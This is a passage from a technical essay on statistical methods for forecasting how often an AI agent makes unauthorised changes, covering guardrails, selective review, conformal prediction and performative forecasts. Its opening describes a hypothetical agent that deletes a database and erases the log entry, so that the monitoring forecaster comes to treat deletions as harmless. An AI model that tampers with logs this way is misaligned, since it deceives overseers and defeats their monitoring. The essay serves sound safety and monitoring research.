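The data may also favour a hypothesis about the wrong event. Suppose the company learns about database deletions from a log that the agent can edit. One hypothesis predicts when deletions happen, and another predicts when the log shows a deletion. While the log is accurate, both predict the same entries, so the data can't change their relative probability. If the agent then deletes a database and erases the entry, the hypothesis about the log predicts the missing entry better and gains probability, and the forecaster comes to treat such deletions as harmless.

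Bengio and colleagues suggest blocking the first instance of tampering. With a small enough $\alpha$, the credible set very probably contains both hypotheses while the log remains accurate. If tampering also counts as harm under the hypothesis about real deletions, the guardrail can block an action that is likely to corrupt the log under that hypothesis. After one successful deception, the guarantee no longer keeps that hypothesis in the credible set, because the data no longer come from it.

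### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose the true rate of unauthorised changes is 3%, but the company considers only 2% and 6%, with equal priors. After 10,000 sessions, 300 of them with unauthorised changes, the odds in favour of 2% are more than $10^{32}$ to one. The forecaster is almost certain that next month will have about 200 such sessions, but it will have about 300. The credible set contains only the 2% hypothesis, so the upper bound on the risk is 2%.

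The posterior doesn't reveal the problem because it only shows how probable the hypotheses are relative to each other. Comparing them directly with the log would reveal it, since a true rate of 2% would produce 300 or more unauthorised changes in fewer than one in a billion such months.

If none of the hypotheses is true, a forecaster can also become confident in one and later in another. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster who assumes that a coin's probability of heads is either 20% or 80%. If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally wrong. But 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about a million to one for 80%, and a later run of tails can reverse those odds. Bengio and colleagues prove that in such a case the posterior comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each hypothesis infinitely often.

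One response is to include so many hypotheses that the truth must be among them. Hutter recommends Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, and its breadth loosens the log-loss bound. If the shortest program for the truth has 1,000 bits, the truth's prior probability is about $2^{-1000}$ and the bound rises from 6.9 to 693 nats. A bound that loose allows the company's forecaster to give 3% instead of 2% for about three years. The credible set would also have to include hypotheses with posteriors below $2^{-1000}$, some of which would probably predict harm from almost any action.

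*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up from LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. It proposes an AI system that approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The argument still requires at least one correct causal model among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing models written in any combination of language, mathematics and code, which can express every known scientific theory.

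Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a predictor which hides harm that the posterior would reveal. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share, before training, that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training loss, and the second is the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers are small, partly because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, but they do not measure either. The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the posterior itself would reveal a hazard.

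### Doing without a true hypothesis

Part of the log-loss bound holds without realisability, because its derivation doesn't assume that $P^*$ is true. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) states that, on any sequence, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior $w$ by at most $\ln(1/w)$. In the 3% example, however, this guarantees only that the forecaster does about as well as the 2% hypothesis. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes sets of hypotheses, necessarily too large for each to have a positive prior, for which every Bayesian average falls steadily further behind while another forecasting method does not. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the existing guarantees for choosing actions do need realisability.

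When the data are i.i.d. and none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves this under certain conditions. Closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average excess log loss per observation. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for i.i.d. data can be restated with the closest hypotheses in place of the truth.

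But the closest hypothesis may be badly wrong about the event that matters. Suppose the agent makes minor unauthorised changes in 2% of sessions and deletes a database in one of 10,000. One hypothesis has the right rate for minor changes but a deletion rate of one in a million. Another has the right deletion rate but a rate of 3% for minor changes. Their excess losses are 0.00036 and 0.0019 nats per session, so the posterior concentrates on the first, which underestimates deletions by a factor of 100.

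*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that if the forecaster's actions affect the data, the closest hypothesis can also change with those actions. With infinitely many hypotheses, the posterior may keep its weight on bad ones forever. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* explains that reliably fast convergence generally requires the set of hypotheses to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding all weighted averages of 2% and 6% to the company's hypotheses would fix its example, because 3% is one of them.

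Another approach replaces exact probabilities with sets of distributions. The company might assume only that the agent oversteps in 1% of bug fixes and somewhere between 4% and 9% of server and database sessions, without assuming how the rate moves within that range. It could then expect between 160 and 260 unauthorised changes a month. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions and the learner chooses the action with the best worst case. The truth has to lie in one of the sets, but no hypothesis has to describe it completely. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn from rewards.

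*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proves error bounds that hold for every distribution in a set, although they are looser than bounds for a single known distribution. A forecaster who uses such a set no longer gives a single calibrated probability, and a set wide enough to contain the true distribution may be too wide to guide a decision.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 to handle uncertainty about mathematical statements, does not require any of the hypotheses to be true. The forecaster's probabilities act as prices in a market, and the method adjusts them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the price of an event stayed at 2% while the event kept happening 3% of the time, a trader could profit forever by buying, so the price has to move. The guarantees hold only in the limit,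 so a company that needs a forecast for next month cannot use them to tell how wrong the current price may be. The known general algorithm is also far too slow to use.

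## Learning when the forecaster's decisions determine which outcomes are seen

Most of the methods so far need the forecaster to learn the outcome of every session. In the agent's log, many outcomes are missing because the company blocked the session or chose not to review it, so the known outcomes are an unrepresentative sample.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this problem its name, with bail as an example. A judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that defendant would fail to return. Doctors have a similar problem when they give a definitive test to only some patients. Medical researchers call it verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces their work on it to 1983.

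### A loop that does not correct itself

Suppose the company blocks any kind of work in which more than 5% of past sessions contained an unauthorised change. It begins with 25 sessions of each of 40 kinds of work, and the true rate is 1% for all of them. By chance, about one of the 40 will have at least two such sessions, an observed rate of 8% or more. The company then blocks that kind of work, so it sees no new outcomes and the forecast stays too high indefinitely.

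A forecast that is too low, by contrast, gets corrected. If work with a true rate of 8% happens to have no bad sessions among its first 25, the company allows it, and later sessions show that the forecast was too low. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry for a bank, which learns whether customers repay only if it lends to them. Checking forecasts against known outcomes would not expose the ones that are too high, because they have no outcomes to check.

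Retraining on the known outcomes can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which every loan applicant would repay, whatever the lender does. One group contains 90% of the applicants and another contains 10%. The lender's model has a single parameter, which can raise the small group's predicted repayment rate only by lowering the large group's. When the lender trains it on everybody, the model gives both groups 50%. But if the lender starts by approving only the small group and retrains on those loans, the parameter rises to its maximum, and the model becomes as certain as it can be that the large group will default. The crude model is partly to blame, since a more flexible one could fit the same loans without predicting defaults in the other group. (Forecasts can also change the outcomes themselves,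 which the next section covers.)

### Weighting a random sample of reviews

The company can avoid the problem by reviewing some sessions at random. Suppose it wants to know how often the agent deletes files without authorisation. The monitor flags 1,000 of the month's 10,000 sessions but blocks none of them, and reviewers read a random sample of the flagged sessions and another of the unflagged ones.

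| Group | Sessions | Reviewed | Deletions found | Weight | Estimated deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 450 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Pooling the reviews gives 5 deletions in 550 sessions, or 0.91%. That is too high because flagged sessions had twice the chance of review. The weights correct for this by counting each reviewed flagged session as ten sessions and each reviewed unflagged session as twenty, so the estimate is 60 deletions in 10,000 sessions, or 0.6%.

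The general method is inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity $\pi_i$ is the probability that somebody observes the outcome of session $i$. Let $R_i$ be 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate for $N$ sessions is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Each term equals $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and zero otherwise, so its expected value is $y_i$. The estimate is therefore right on average, no matter how the propensities vary between sessions.

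Any one estimate can still be far off. A third of the 0.6% estimate comes from a single unflagged session. If the reviewers had read one without a deletion in its place, the estimate would have been 0.4%, and if they had found one more deletion in the unflagged group, it would have been 0.8%. One deletion in 450 reviews is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 95 deletions among the 9,000 unflagged sessions.

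Smaller propensities make this problem worse. Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe measures its fraud detection. Stripe lets through a random fraction of the payments it would normally block, and the fraction falls as the fraud score rises. If the highest-scoring payments have a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through, each one that does counts as 10,000 payments. Manapat attributes sudden jumps in Stripe's estimates to such payments entering or leaving a 90-day window. He also warns that repeated attempts with one card are not independent, so Stripe should allow or block a customer's whole payment session.

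### What the weights assume

The method requires that every kind of session has a known, positive chance of review, and that nothing missing from the records affects both which sessions are chosen and their outcomes. Both conditions hold by design if the company picks sessions with a random number generator and records each one's propensity. The company can change the propensities as it learns, provided it sets each session's before the draw.

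Estimates can be biased when reviewers choose which sessions to read. Suppose the 9,000 unflagged sessions include 900 in which the user complained, with 18 deletions, and 8,100 others, with 2. The reviewers still read 450 sessions, but they favour those with complaints and read 225 of each kind, finding about 4.6 deletions on average. If the log does not record complaints, the forecaster gives every session a weight of 20 and estimates about 91 deletions on average, when there are only 20. If the log does record them, the forecaster can give sessions with complaints a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 36, and the estimate is right on average.

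*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that nobody can adjust for such a factor without observing it. More data from the same reviewers would make the forecaster more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

The other condition fails if the company always blocks some kind of session, because the propensity is then zero and the weight is undefined. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. They suggest using experts' judgement to fill in the missing outcomes where experts decide consistently. The company would then treat an action as harmful if its reviewers nearly always block it, which would preserve any mistake the reviewers share.

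### Combining weights with predictions

Sometimes the forecaster has to estimate the propensities, for example when users decide whether to rate a session. A doubly robust estimate then gives some protection against errors. It starts from a model's prediction $\hat\mu(x_i)$ for every session and uses the observed outcomes to correct it:

$$\hat\theta_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\mu(x_i)+\frac{R_i\,(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i))}{\hat\pi(x_i)}\right]$$

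If the true rate in some context is $\mu$ and the true propensity is $\pi$, the expected error there is

$$(\mu-\hat\mu)\left(\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}-1\right)$$

The doubly robust estimate has zero average error if either the prediction or the propensity is right. Suppose the true rate is 4% but the model predicts 3%, and the true propensity is 10% but the forecaster estimates 8%. On average, weighting alone gives 5%, the model alone gives 3%, and the doubly robust estimate gives 4.25%. The doubly robust estimate is therefore off by 0.25 percentage points, while each of the other two is off by 1.

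The correction helps less with the noise from rare events. If the model predicted a 1% chance of a deletion in the one unflagged session that had one, the difference between outcome and prediction is 0.99, which is still multiplied by 20.

*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sessions that resemble each other. When computing the clustered standard error, the forecaster replaces each session's outcome with that session's value of the term in square brackets. If users' willingness to give ratings depends on earlier exchanges, both models also need a summary of the conversation so far.

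Zeng and colleagues tested this on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees, for which people had rated qualities such as humour and toxicity. They hid some of the ratings and tried to recover the averages. Intervals from the remaining ratings alone missed the true averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer, but for humour, the interval that assumed independence still missed the true average, while the clustered interval contained it. However, they chose which ratings to hide using a formula based only on recorded information, which guaranteed that the test met the method's main assumption. Real users may withhold ratings for reasons that are not in the log. They also warn that the estimate is unstable when propensities are close to zero.

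### Actions that never happened

If the company will keep the same blocks next month, it needs only the rate among the sessions it allows. If it is considering removing the blocks, it also needs to know what the agent would have done in the blocked sessions.

Sometimes the proposed action is enough to determine a blocked session's outcome. A reviewer can tell, without running a command, that it would delete a folder outside the task. If the company defines the event as issuing such a command, as Caldwell and colleagues do with forbidden requests, the outcome is known even though the session was blocked. But reviewers may not know whether a backup would have limited the damage, or what the agent would have done next. Running the command in a realistic copy of the system can answer some of these questions.

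*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgement in a medical setting where treatment decisions make it impossible to observe whether some patients would have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients separately, because the experts' answers are informed guesses. The company should likewise keep its reviewers' guesses separate from outcomes that occurred.

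Without any such judgement, the forecaster can still calculate a best and a worst case. Suppose the company blocks 200 of 10,000 sessions and estimates from random review that 50 of the rest contain deletions. Without the blocks, between 50 and 250 sessions would have contained deletions, or 0.5% to 2.5%. The width of this range, 2 percentage points, equals the share of sessions blocked. If reviewers are sure that 40 of the blocked sessions would have contained a deletion and that 120 would not, the range shrinks to between 0.9% and 1.3%.

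*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in D'Amour's work on small loans. He could check a model stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made the loans it would have refused. But he had no repayment data for the loans that only the model would have approved.

A comparison of two decision procedures can be more precise than an evaluation of either one. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove this for trials that randomise whether a human decision-maker sees an AI recommendation. Suppose the company shows its forecasts to reviewers in a random half of 10,000 sessions:

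| | Allowed | Allowed, with deletion | Allowed, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the forecast | 4,800 | 20 | 4,780 |
| Reviewer does not | 4,850 | 40 | 4,810 |

Randomisation makes the number of sessions that would have been harmless if allowed about the same in both halves. Reviewers who saw the forecast allowed 30 fewer of these sessions, so they must have blocked about 30 more. The company can weigh those 30 needless blocks against the 20 deletions avoided, without knowing how many harmless sessions either group blocked. This comparison requires that the forecast affect outcomes only through the reviewer's decision, so the agent must not see it.

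Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received risk scores for a random subset of bail hearings. The scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the scores automatically would have produced more errors in predicting failure to appear in court and new violent crime.

### Prediction sets when past results choose the next test

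Companies often use earlier results to decide what to test next. Suppose a company predicts how many files an agent will change in each task, then tests more of the tasks with the highest predictions. The old prediction errors and the next one are no longer exchangeable, so ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Past results affect which context comes next, but behaviour within each context stays the same.

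The solution is again to weight each past error, this time by the probability of its context under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. If the share of database tasks rises from 20% to 80%, each database task gets a weight of 4 and each other task a weight of 0.25. In a log of 20 database tasks and 80 others, the past errors have a total weight of 100. A new database task adds 4, so the past errors make up 96% of the total, which is enough for a 90% prediction set. With only 4 database tasks and 16 others, they make up 20 out of 24, or 83%. This is less than 90%, so the set must include every possible outcome.

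These weights would be right if the company had fixed the new shares in advance. Since the shares depend on the log, the forecaster must also work out, for each past task, what the rule would have been if that task and the new one had swapped places. The new outcome is unknown, so the forecaster repeats the calculation for every possible value.

Fannjiang and colleagues cover one round of selection. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution with a probability density $f$. Imagine that the forecaster knows the values of all $n+1$ observations but not their order. The weight of observation $i$ is the probability that it came last:

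$$w_i = \frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(n+1)=i} f(z_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,z_{\sigma(n+1)})}{\sum_{\sigma} f(z_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,z_{\sigma(n+1)})}$$

Here $\sigma$ runs over all possible orders. When the data are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so each weight is $1/(n+1)$ and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

The theorem still requires assumptions, because the forecaster has to know $f$ well enough to compare the orders. If behaviour within each context is stable, that part of $f$ cancels out, and the forecaster needs only the selection rule, meaning the probability of choosing each context after every possible history. A company can calculate these probabilities if it selects tests with a randomised algorithm, but not if its engineers choose them by intuition.

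The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because twenty observations have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders. Even if the first 100 tests were i.i.d. and past results determined only the next five, it would take about 12 billion steps. Prinster and colleagues suggest an approximation that considers only the most recent selections, which takes about 11,000 steps if it uses the last two. In experiments on protein design and on choosing training data, versions that used the last two to four selections kept their target coverage where simpler methods did not. However, some of the protein prediction sets were infinitely wide, and making them reliably finite required limiting how far the selection rule could move.

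### The cost of exploration

The only cost of reviewing past sessions is paying the reviewers. At $10 per review, the 550 reviews in the earlier example cost $5,500. The US tax authority, the IRS, similarly pays for about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate unpaid tax. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used data from these audits to compare ways of selecting tax returns. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but badly biased the estimate of total unpaid tax. Including a small share of random audits removed most of the bias, though random audits also burden honest taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues propose selecting returns at random but giving those with higher predicted risk a higher chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it noisier.

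Letting blocked sessions go ahead costs more, because some will do harm. Suppose the company blocks 200 sessions a month because it forecasts unauthorised changes in 30% of them. Each block costs the user $20 in lost work, and each unauthorised change costs $200, so blocking is worthwhile if the true rate exceeds 10%. If the forecast is right, releasing ten of the blocked sessions at random costs an extra $400 on average. If the true rate is only 1%, the blocks waste $3,600 every month. Ten releases without an unauthorised change would be good evidence that the forecast is too high, since there is only a 3% chance of this if the forecast is right.

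Pacchiano and colleagues use a method that explores without a random draw. It adds each new case to the training data as if the case had turned out well, retrains the model, and accepts the case if the model then predicts success. Wrong acceptances produce outcomes that correct the model. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) notes that this optimism increases the number of wrong acceptances. The method also leaves the forecaster without known propensities, so the overall rate is harder to estimate from the results.

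A company can also limit how far a new version of its agent departs from one it already trusts. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, cap how much more likely any action can be under the new version than under the old. With a cap of five, the new version's rate of harm can be at most five times the old one's. Their method uses the old version's outcomes to choose a cap that keeps the expected harm within a stated limit. Because this guarantee is about the average, an unlucky sample could still lead the company to choose a cap that is too loose. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, instead bound the probability of exceeding the limit, but their guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Both methods need the probability that each version gives to an action, and neither covers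 changes in how the world responds to that action.

For catastrophic actions, even a few random releases may cost too much. If deleting a production database costs $1 million and the forecast probability of deletion is 30%, each release has an expected cost of $300,000. The company should keep blocking such actions, test them in copies of the system, and publish a range instead of a single rate for how often they would cause harm without the block.

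## Forecasts that change the behaviour they predict

Some American school districts forecast which students are unlikely to graduate and give those students extra help. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) points out that if the help works, the students graduate and a correct warning looks like a mistake. A forecast is performative if issuing it changes the probability of the event it is about. Performative forecasts can be self-defeating, like these warnings when the help works, or self-fulfilling, meaning that they make themselves come true.

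Suppose the company has a riskier version of its agent and publishes a monthly forecast of the agent's rate of unauthorised changes. If the forecast exceeds 5%, the company switches on a safeguard that makes the agent ask for approval more often, and the rate is 1%. Otherwise the safeguard stays off and the rate is 8%, so no single number can be a correct forecast.

More data would not help. A log from months without the safeguard supports a forecast of 8%, but that forecast switches the safeguard on, which makes the forecast wrong. If the forecaster then says 1%, the safeguard is switched off and the new forecast is wrong too. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe this regress, in which each correction provokes a reaction that calls for another correction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem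 to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible.

### When a correct number exists

The regress can end if the response changes gradually. Suppose the company instead applies the safeguard to a share of sessions that rises steadily with the forecast, from none at 0% to all of them at 10%. Up to that point, a forecast of $P$ leads to a rate of

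$$R(P) = 0.08 - 0.7P$$

A forecast of 4.7% is then correct, because it puts the safeguard on 47% of sessions, and 0.47 × 1% + 0.53 × 8% is 4.7%.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon proved that a correct forecast exists whenever the response is continuous and bounded. For a single probability, the rate $R(P)$ lies between 0 and 1, so $R(P)-P$ is at least zero when $P=0$ and at most zero when $P=1$. If $R$ is continuous, this difference must be zero for some $P$, and that forecast equals the rate. Both proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several forecasts at once. The theorem does not apply to the company's original rule because the rate jumps from 8% to 1% without passing through the values between.

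The proof does not give the correct number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. For example, if the company's staff applied the safeguard to half as many sessions as the rule requires, the correct forecast would be 5.9% instead of 4.7%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

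A forecast can also have more than one correct value. Suppose the company has no safeguard, but a high forecast drives away its careful users, so the rate is 8% after any forecast above 5% and 1% after any other. Forecasts of 1% and 8% are then both self-fulfilling. An auditor who sees a perfectly calibrated record of 8% forecasts cannot tell from the record that forecasts of 1% would also have been correct.

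### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Many forecasters deal with changing data by retraining their model on the latest outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse what happens when the model itself causes the change. Let $\theta$ be the forecasting model, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of the data once people act on its forecasts, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on an observation $z$, such as the squared error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back:

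$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Under the gradual rule, the stable forecast is 4.7%, with an expected Brier score of 0.045. The optimal forecast is 10%. It triggers the safeguard in every session, so the rate falls to 1% and the expected score is 0.09² + 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.018. This forecast is ten times too high, but it scores better because a 1% event is easier to predict than a 4.7% event. An auditor who rewards forecasters for low Brier scores could therefore encourage them to overstate the risk.

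Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example the data respond so strongly that the result allows a gap wider than the whole range from 0 to 1, so it doesn't help. Stability is also easier to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forecaster can check it using only the data that the model produced, whereas optimality depends on the data that every other model would have produced.

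Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. When the forecast is a single rate scored by squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so the condition is that the rate always moves by less than the forecast does.

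The gradual rule meets this condition, because the rate moves by 0.7 points for each point of change in the forecast. From a starting forecast of 8%, monthly retraining gives forecasts of 2.4%, 6.3%, 3.6% and 5.5%, and comes within 0.1 points of the stable forecast after ten months. The theorem assumes that the response stays the same throughout, which is a strong assumption for a system that its supplier may update at any time.

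Now suppose the safeguard's share of sessions rises twice as steeply, from none at a forecast of 2.5% to all at 7.5%. There is still a correct forecast, 4.8%, but the rate now falls by 1.4 points for each point the forecast rises. If retraining starts from a forecast of 5%, the forecasts swing more and more widely until they alternate between 1% and 8%, as they do under the original 5% threshold. If the forecaster moved only halfway to the latest rate each month, the forecasts would settle at 4.8%. Under the 5% threshold, they would not settle even then, because they would keep crossing the threshold.

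### Calibration for any response

Perdomo shows that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated even if the response jumps. The method uses an online calibration algorithm that works against an opponent. The forecaster runs it for $n$ sessions while people respond to the forecasts, and saves the forecasting rule used in each session. For every later session, the forecaster picks one of the saved rules at random.

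Calibration here means passing a set of tests $C$. Each test $c$ gives a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of context $x$ and forecast $p$. If the algorithm's total weighted error after $n$ sessions is at most $B(n)$ on every test, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new forecaster satisfies

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(p-y)\big]\Big| \le \frac{B(n)}{n} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln|C|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

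for every test in $C$. The theorem needs no smoothness assumption on the response, because the algorithm already allows for an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. People who react to a forecast can do no worse than that. Foster and Vohra's randomised forecaster lacks this protection, because its opponent has to choose before seeing the forecast.

The theorem assumes that contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that forecasts do not affect which contexts occur, and that the response rule never changes. It also needs a lot of data. With ten tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and 95% confidence, the error could be as large as 12 percentage points after 10,000 sessions and 1.2 points after a million.

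Passing the tests may also mean very little. Suppose the company forecasts each session separately, keeps the 5% threshold, and chooses at random between forecasts of 5% and 5.1%. If $w$ is the share of sessions that get 5%, the average forecast equals the average rate when

$$5w + 5.1(1-w) = 8w + 1(1-w)$$

which gives $w \approx 0.58$. Both averages are then 5.04%. Smooth tests treat these two forecasts as nearly the same, so the errors on the two sides of the threshold cancel, and the smooth calibration error is less than 0.002 percentage points per session.

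But the agent makes unauthorised changes in 8% of the sessions with a forecast of 5%, where the safeguard is off, and in 1% of those with a forecast of 5.1%, where it is on. Neither forecast matches the actual rate, which an auditor could discover by grouping sessions by their exact forecast. The random draw alone decides which 42% of sessions get the safeguard. In 10,000 sessions the company can expect about 504 unauthorised changes, compared with 100 if the safeguard were always on.

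Perdomo proves that forecasters who pass suitable tests are performatively stable under squared error, but that they can be about as inaccurate as possible. In his example, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one percentage point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more passes every continuous test to within any chosen tolerance. The squared error is about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of it. If the forecaster had always said 0%, the event's probability would have been 1% and the squared error 0.01.

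### A separate forecast for each response

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) avoids the problem by forecasting the outcome under each possible response. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions. The company would publish two forecasts, 8% without the safeguard and 1% with it, and both remain correct whatever it decides.

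The original forecast failed because the company used one number both to decide on the safeguard and to describe the result. If the company instead bases its decision only on the forecast of the rate without the safeguard, which is 8%, it turns the safeguard on. The forecaster can then correctly announce that next month's rate will be 1%.

This works if the response d-separates the forecast from the outcome in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. That means the response blocks every path along which the forecast could carry information about the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the recorded response, and nothing unrecorded affects both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows only the graph needs this condition, because if it fails, some system with the same graph has no correct forecast.

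The condition fails if users read the forecast and start giving the agent more careful instructions, because the rate without the safeguard then depends on what the company published. The company could treat the warning as part of the response and forecast separately for users who saw it and users who did not.

A less obvious failure occurs when operators do not record the reasons for their response. Suppose the work is unusually hard in one week out of ten, and the rate with the safeguard is 5% in those weeks and 1% in the others. Operators switch the safeguard on in hard weeks whatever the forecast, but do not record why. After a high forecast, they switch it on every week, so the average rate with it is 1.4%. After a low forecast, they switch it on only in hard weeks, so the rate with it is 5%. The correct forecast of the rate with the safeguard again depends on which forecast is issued.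 If operators record which weeks are hard, the forecaster can make separate forecasts for hard weeks and other weeks.

Conditional forecasts also simplify retraining. If the condition holds and every response has some chance of following any forecast, retraining once on enough data produces the correct forecasts, and further retraining does not change them.

### Scores that reward a false alarm

A proper score such as the Brier score normally rewards honesty, but it can reward a false forecast when the forecast affects the company's response. Suppose the true rate without the safeguard is 4%, so the company should leave it off. A forecaster who says 4% expects a Brier score of 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.038. If the forecaster says 6% instead, the company switches the safeguard on, and only the forecast for sessions with the safeguard is scored. That forecast is 1%, which is correct, so the expected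 score improves to 0.0099. Nobody finds out that the 6% was false, because no session runs without the safeguard.

Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the response can depend on the forecasts in any way, ordinary proper scores cannot guarantee honest forecasts even for the response that occurs. Some decision rules lead to the less predictable outcome whenever the forecasts are honest. Choosing some responses at random does not solve the problem. In one example, where a third of the decisions are random, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24 and a dishonest one 0.22 (lower is better).

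One fix is to make the forecaster share the cost of the decision. This works if the company always picks the response that looks best according to the forecasts. Suppose the safeguard costs $8 per session in lost time and each unauthorised change costs $200. The expected cost per session is $8 without the safeguard, where the rate is 4%, and $10 with it. The company charges the forecaster this cost plus $1 times the Brier score. An honest forecaster expects to pay $8.04, and one who says 6% expects to pay $10.01.

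Without the Brier part, forecasts of 2% and 4% would receive the same penalty, since both lead to the right decision. But the multiplier on the Brier score has to be smaller than the difference in expected cost between the responses, which is $2 here. Otherwise a forecaster might gain by causing a bad decision that makes the outcome easier to predict. The company therefore needs to know the smallest this difference could be, which is zero if the true rate without the safeguard could be 5%.

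The other repair removes the reward for making outcomes predictable. Suppose $n$ sessions follow the same set of forecasts, and response $a$ occurs in $n_a$ of them. Let $f_a$ be the forecast for that response and $\hat p_a$ the observed frequency. The forecaster's penalty is

$$\hat D = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\left[(\hat p_a-f_a)^2-\frac{\hat p_a(1-\hat p_a)}{n_a-1}\right]$$

The subtracted fraction estimates how large the squared gap would be by chance alone. The expected penalty is therefore zero if the forecasts are correct for the responses that occur, however unpredictable the outcomes are, and positive if the forecasts are wrong. A forecaster no longer gains by saying 6% instead of 4%, but is penalised for it only if some sessions run without the safeguard and expose the error.

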